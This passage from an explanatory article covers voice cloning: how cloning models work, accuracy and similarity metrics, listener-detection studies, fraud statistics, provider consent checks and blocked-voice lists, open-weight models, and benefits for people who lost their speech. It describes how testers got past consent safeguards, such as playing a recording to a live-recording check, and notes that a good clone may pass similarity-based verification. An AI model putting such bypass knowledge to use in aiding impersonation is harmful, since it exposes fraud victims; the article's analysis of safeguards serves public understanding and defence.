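The Danish bill concerns sharing, so it wouldn't require a generator to refuse anything. Its main aim is to make platforms remove illegal imitations quickly. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the earlier draft relied on the EU's Digital Services Act for this. Once Danish law makes an imitation illegal, people can report it through the Act's existing procedures. That helps after a fake has appeared, whereas Sora's upload rule was meant to stop it being made.

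Under the earlier draft, protection lasted 50 years after death. King died in 1968, so such a rule would no longer cover the videos of him that caused the trouble on Sora. Rogers, who died in 2003, would be protected until 2053. A fixed period is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives historians and film-makers a date after which they don't need an estate's permission.

The Danish proposal covers only realistic imitations, so an ordinary political cartoon is safe. Realistic satire is a harder case. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) says the earlier draft exempted caricature, satire, parody and social criticism unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The October bill has a similar exception and limit, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

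The limit is understandable. Stampe points to hundreds of fake posts about Greenland that misused the politician Karsten Hønge, and adding the word "satire" to such posts shouldn't make them lawful. But good satire sometimes fools people, and its author can't control who reposts it without the context that shows it is satire. Stampe admits that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. Platforms will have to decide first, though, often within hours, and few people will go to court to get a satirical post restored.

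## Voice cloning

Voice cloning generates new speech that sounds like a particular person, usually from a short recording of them. Sora's consent system covered faces and voices together, but a voice alone is enough to deceive someone over the phone.

### How a system copies a voice

Most cloning systems work roughly like this:

1. An encoder, a network trained on the speech of many people, converts the sample into numbers that describe how the speaker sounds, including pitch, timbre and accent. These may form one short list, called a speaker embedding, or a longer sequence that preserves more of the delivery.
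2. The user types the new text, and the software splits it into small units.
3. A speech generator predicts the audio for that text. It uses the encoded sample throughout, much as an image generator uses the embedding of a prompt.
4. A decoder turns the prediction into sound.

Some systems clone a voice by continuing a sample of it. The generator receives the sample and its transcript, followed by the new text, and produces speech for the new text as if the same person were still talking. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) found that adding a separate reference recording raised similarity to the speaker from 0.726 to 0.752 on an English test.

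An "instant" clone leaves the generator's weights unchanged and needs very little audio. The standard test supplies about three seconds, according to the *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026). For a "professional" clone, the service trains the model further on longer recordings.

A cloned voice normally keeps the accent and mood of the sample. Users can change the delivery through settings such as speed and expressiveness, or by typing hesitations like "um" into the text. Some newer systems also accept a description such as "frightened and out of breath". *PilotTTS* (2026) describes separate pathways for the speaker's identity and the speaking style. This control is useful to audiobook producers, but also to a scammer who wants to imitate a daughter sobbing and has only a cheerful holiday video of her.

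### Word error rate and speaker similarity

Word error rate measures prompt faithfulness. Speech-recognition software transcribes the generated audio, and the score compares the transcript with the requested text:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, missing and added words, and *N* is the number of words requested. If a clone of "I need help, please call me back" leaves out "me", the rate is 1/7, or about 14%.

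Speaker similarity measures how well generated speech preserves the speaker's identity. An encoder computes an embedding **r** of the real recording and an embedding **g** of the generated speech. The score, SIM, is the cosine similarity between them, as in CLIPScore.

On the English part of Seed-TTS-Eval, the usual test, *PilotTTS* reports a word error rate of 1.50% and a similarity of 0.815. F5-TTS, a popular open-weight model, scored 1.83% and 0.647 in the same comparison. If errors were independent, a system with a 1.50% error rate would get all seven words of the sentence above right about 90% of the time. Recent accuracy gains are small. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) reports an average error of 2.51% across English, Chinese and difficult Chinese sentences, compared with 2.95% for the best earlier system.

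The best scores on the test have little room to improve. When ByteDance introduced it in 2024, real recordings of the same person scored only about 0.73 for similarity. A clone can score higher because it copies the mood and microphone sound of one sample, whereas a person sounds slightly different in each recording.

Similarity scores also depend on the encoder used to compute them. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) found that two encoders often ranked systems differently, and that reducing word errors made speech less natural and expressive. The system with the fewest errors may therefore not be the most convincing in a phone call.

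### Why filters on words do little

Harmless text can become dangerous when spoken in a cloned voice. A stranded traveller or an actor in a radio play might use the words "I need help, please call me back", but a thief might also play them to a mother in her son's voice. The provider has the text and the voice sample, but usually doesn't know whose voice it is or who will hear the result.

Some voice fraud contains suspicious words that a text filter could reasonably flag. In January 2024, for example, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But the US Federal Trade Commission reports that some of the costliest impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. Real banks send alerts too, so a filter strict enough to stop the fake ones would also block legitimate messages.

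### Can people hear the difference?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs' instant tool to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without mentioning AI, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener said yes for 83% of pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, 100% of pairs of real clips from one person, and 11% of pairs of real clips from two similar-sounding people.

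Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. This task is less realistic, since people who answer the phone don't usually expect to have to judge whether a voice is real.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of audio each. In one experiment, 50 British listeners heard only clones and real voices. In another, 50 more also heard generic AI voices that did not copy a specific person.

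*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is the largest study. In an online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about real recordings and speech from 138 systems. Müller also works at Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning.

| Experiment | AI speech recognised as AI (%) | Real speech recognised as real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 60.8 | 67.4 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 42 | 62 |
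| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added (clones only in the second column) | 30 | 72 |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 71.2 | 64.1 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 61.3 | 64.1 |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns, so Lavan and colleagues' listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones, if at all. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every clip, which may have made the real voices harder to recognise. Müller and Choong's overall figure looks better partly because it includes older systems. Their result for commercial products is almost the same as that of Barrington and colleagues.

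In a similar game in 2021, listeners recognised 72.9% of the fakes and 72.7% of the real recordings. Müller and Choong conclude that people now distrust real speech more. They may be right, but the two games used different recordings, and the fakes in a test affect how people judge the real voices in it. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners labelled the same human recordings "human" 81% of the time when they were mixed with generic AI voices, but 62% when mixed with clones. The fall in recognition of real recordings since 2021 could therefore come partly from better fakes in the later game.

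Knowing the speaker may not help listeners much in detecting a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera et al., 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies, including one in which students recognised a clone of their own professor in only 37% of cases. Realistic scripts may not help either. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham et al., 2026), listeners heard human and AI voices read the openings of scam calls and were right 37.5% of the time. However, the AI voices were generic, and a study with only 22 listeners and 16 clips is weak evidence that people do worse than chance.

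None of these experiments tested whether frightened parents could detect a clone of their own child's voice over a bad phone line. Fear and poor sound would presumably make detection harder, but in a real conversation the parent could ask questions.

Practice helps a little. Müller and Choong's players, who learned the answer after every clip, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after 15. A check that doesn't depend on hearing is safer. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports a researcher's advice that families agree on a safe word. Hanging up and calling the person's usual number is another such check.

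### How much fraud involves cloned voices?

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, according to the FTC, and nearly one in three fraud reports was about one. The FTC doesn't count scams that use AI or voice cloning separately, and the total includes scams by text, email and social media message.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, has a category for AI, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The table compares those losses with all reported losses for some crimes in which a cloned voice might be useful. "Business email compromise" means posing as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment.

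| Type of fraud | All losses ($ million) | Losses in complaints that mention AI ($ million) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3 |
| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Technical and customer support | 2,135 | 19 | 0.9 |
| Confidence and romance | 929 | 19 | 2.0 |
| Government impersonation | 798 | 7 | 0.9 |

Even among AI-related losses, cloned voices in phone calls account for a minority. About 71% come from investment fraud, in which criminals also use chatbots to write messages and AI videos of celebrities to advertise. The closest figure for cloned-voice calls covers "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these, about 0.6% of the AI-related total.

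Some of that $5 million may not involve cloning, since criminals ran such scams long before the technology existed. A sobbing stranger on a crackly line can pass for a grandchild. But many victims never report the crime, and someone fooled by a good clone may not realise that AI was involved. Losses to voice cloning could therefore be many times $5 million, but official figures don't show that cloning accounts for a large share of impersonation fraud.

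Financial losses also measure only part of the harm. A parent who hears a clone of their child's voice screaming, then finds the child safe at school, may lose no money but still have spent ten minutes terrified.

### Consumer Reports' test and spoken consent

In March 2025 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six popular products lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami describes what each one required:

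| Product | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | tick a box to confirm permission | no obstacle |
| Resemble AI | record the sample live | testers played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | record a specific consent statement | hard to fake without a clone from another service |

Account checks were weak too. Claburn notes in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address. Verifying identity or a payment card would help police find the user later, though it wouldn't prove that the speaker had agreed.

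Tick-boxes haven't disappeared. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish voice system, admits that a user's statement is the only barrier to misuse of its instant clones. For professional clones, the speaker must also read a text live, and software compares the reading with the uploaded sample. If **s** is the embedding of the sample and **l** that of the live reading, such a check accepts the speaker when

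cos(**s**, **l**) ≥ *t*,

where the provider chooses the threshold *t*. A new text each time stops people from using an old recording. But this comparison is nearly the same as the speaker similarity score that developers of cloning systems try to maximise, so a good clone from elsewhere may pass. Banks that identify customers by voice have the same problem.

A detector for synthetic speech would make the check harder to fool. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only 83.7% of the time on speech from one common family of open models. Such detectors often do worse on speech from systems they weren't trained on.

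Anyone who passes Descript's check with a cloned voice already has a working clone, so this weakness is less serious than it sounds. The check stops people who have only a recording, the group a provider can most usefully stop. If every hosted service adopted it, a fraudster would have to make the first clone with an open-weight model.

### Company rules and blocked voices

In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which could clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio, but it chose to delay wide release and gave access only to a small group of partners. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell audiences that the voice was AI-generated, and they couldn't let their own users make clones. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. A year later it still hadn't released Voice Engine widely. In late 2025 it began to offer custom voices to approved business customers.

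The published rules of the four companies differed mainly in who could make a clone. These are the rules as they stood in 2025:

| Company | Who could clone a voice | Evidence of consent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | approved customers | recording of a set consent statement |
| Google | approved customers | recording of a set consent statement |
| Microsoft | approved customers | recorded statement, which software compares with the sample |
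| ElevenLabs | paying members of the public | tick-box for instant clones, voice verification for professional ones |

Approval gives a provider someone to hold responsible and keeps out thieves with stolen cards, but it also excludes users such as a podcaster who wants to correct one mispronounced word. ElevenLabs' instant tool, available for as little as $5 a month, serves that podcaster well, but it was also used to make the fake audio for the Biden call. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the audio earned $150.

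OpenAI proposed in 2024 that any widely released voice-cloning system should have a list of prominent people whose voices it refuses to imitate. ElevenLabs introduced such a list that year. In a test in May 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that ElevenLabs blocked clones of American and British politicians but not of some prominent EU politicians.

A list of blocked voices can protect a president, but not someone's daughter whose voice nobody has registered. It can also block the wrong person. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that it resembled hers. OpenAI said the voice belonged to a different actor, who was using her natural speaking voice. A filter based only on similarity could stop that actor from cloning her own voice.

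Watermarks do little during a call, because the person who answers has no detector. They are more useful to an investigator or a journalist who has a recording.

### Open-weight voice models

Anyone can remove the consent check from a model they run themselves, and voice models are small. F5-TTS has about 0.3 billion parameters, according to *SemaVoice* (2026), so its weights take up about 0.6 GB at two bytes per parameter, and it can run on an ordinary computer. *RSE-TTS* (2026) describes a cloning model with 118 million parameters and a word error rate of 1.33% on English.

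Open models are also nearly as convincing as commercial ones. Müller and Choong's listeners recognised 65.9% of the speech from the type of model that dominates open releases as synthetic, compared with 61.3% for commercial systems. F5-TTS and similar models were easier to spot, at 76.8%, but researchers continue to improve models that are already public. *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) raised F5-TTS's speaker similarity from 0.664 to 0.685 by changing how it generates speech.

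Withdrawing a model after release is hard. Microsoft published VibeVoice, an open speech model, in August 2025. Within weeks, Microsoft found that people had used the model in ways the company hadn't intended and disabled its code page, but users already had copies.

Strict rules on hosted services are probably less effective against voice fraud than against casual image abuse. Many of the people who made abusive images with Grok seem to have acted on a whim, whereas a phone scammer expects to make money and can spend an afternoon installing voice-cloning software on their own computer. Rules still matter for pranks, bullying and harassment, where the person with the recording is often a classmate or former partner who wouldn't go to that trouble.

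### People who have lost their speech

Voice cloning can give someone with motor neurone disease or throat cancer a synthetic voice that resembles their own. *When voices can be cloned* cites research in which users of communication aids judged AI voices partly by whether they recognised themselves in the voice. Some patients have few old recordings, so being able to clone a voice from a small sample matters. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes experiments that cloned the voices of 12 people, six of whom had a voice disorder, from about one minute of speech each.

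Voice clones can also help listeners. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* reports that people understood clones better than the original speakers in noise, and that this was also true for elderly listeners and with a filter that imitated a cochlear implant.

Matching a spoken consent statement to the voice being cloned is the best safeguard against voice theft, but it is the worst for these patients. Those who can no longer speak can't read the statement aloud, and those whose speech has changed may not match a recording from before the illness. Patients who expect to lose their voice can record the statement in advance, but a stroke comes without warning. A provider could instead accept a written or typed statement that a clinician confirms. This would be slow, but each patient needs only one clone, and a fraudster would find the process hard to repeat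 at scale.

Limited release can allow for such cases. One of OpenAI's Voice Engine partners, a hospital group, restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using a video she had recorded for a school project. But patients whose hospitals aren't partners don't benefit. Watermarks and identity checks burden patients much less, provided the watermark is inaudible and the check doesn't require speech.

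Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants in *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026) asked for explicit consent, disclosure when a voice is synthetic, and accountability for misuse.

Blocked-voice lists, which prevent users from cloning certain people's voices, affect few patients but need exceptions. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives using an ElevenLabs clone of her earlier voice. A strict ban on cloning politicians' voices would have prevented her from using it.
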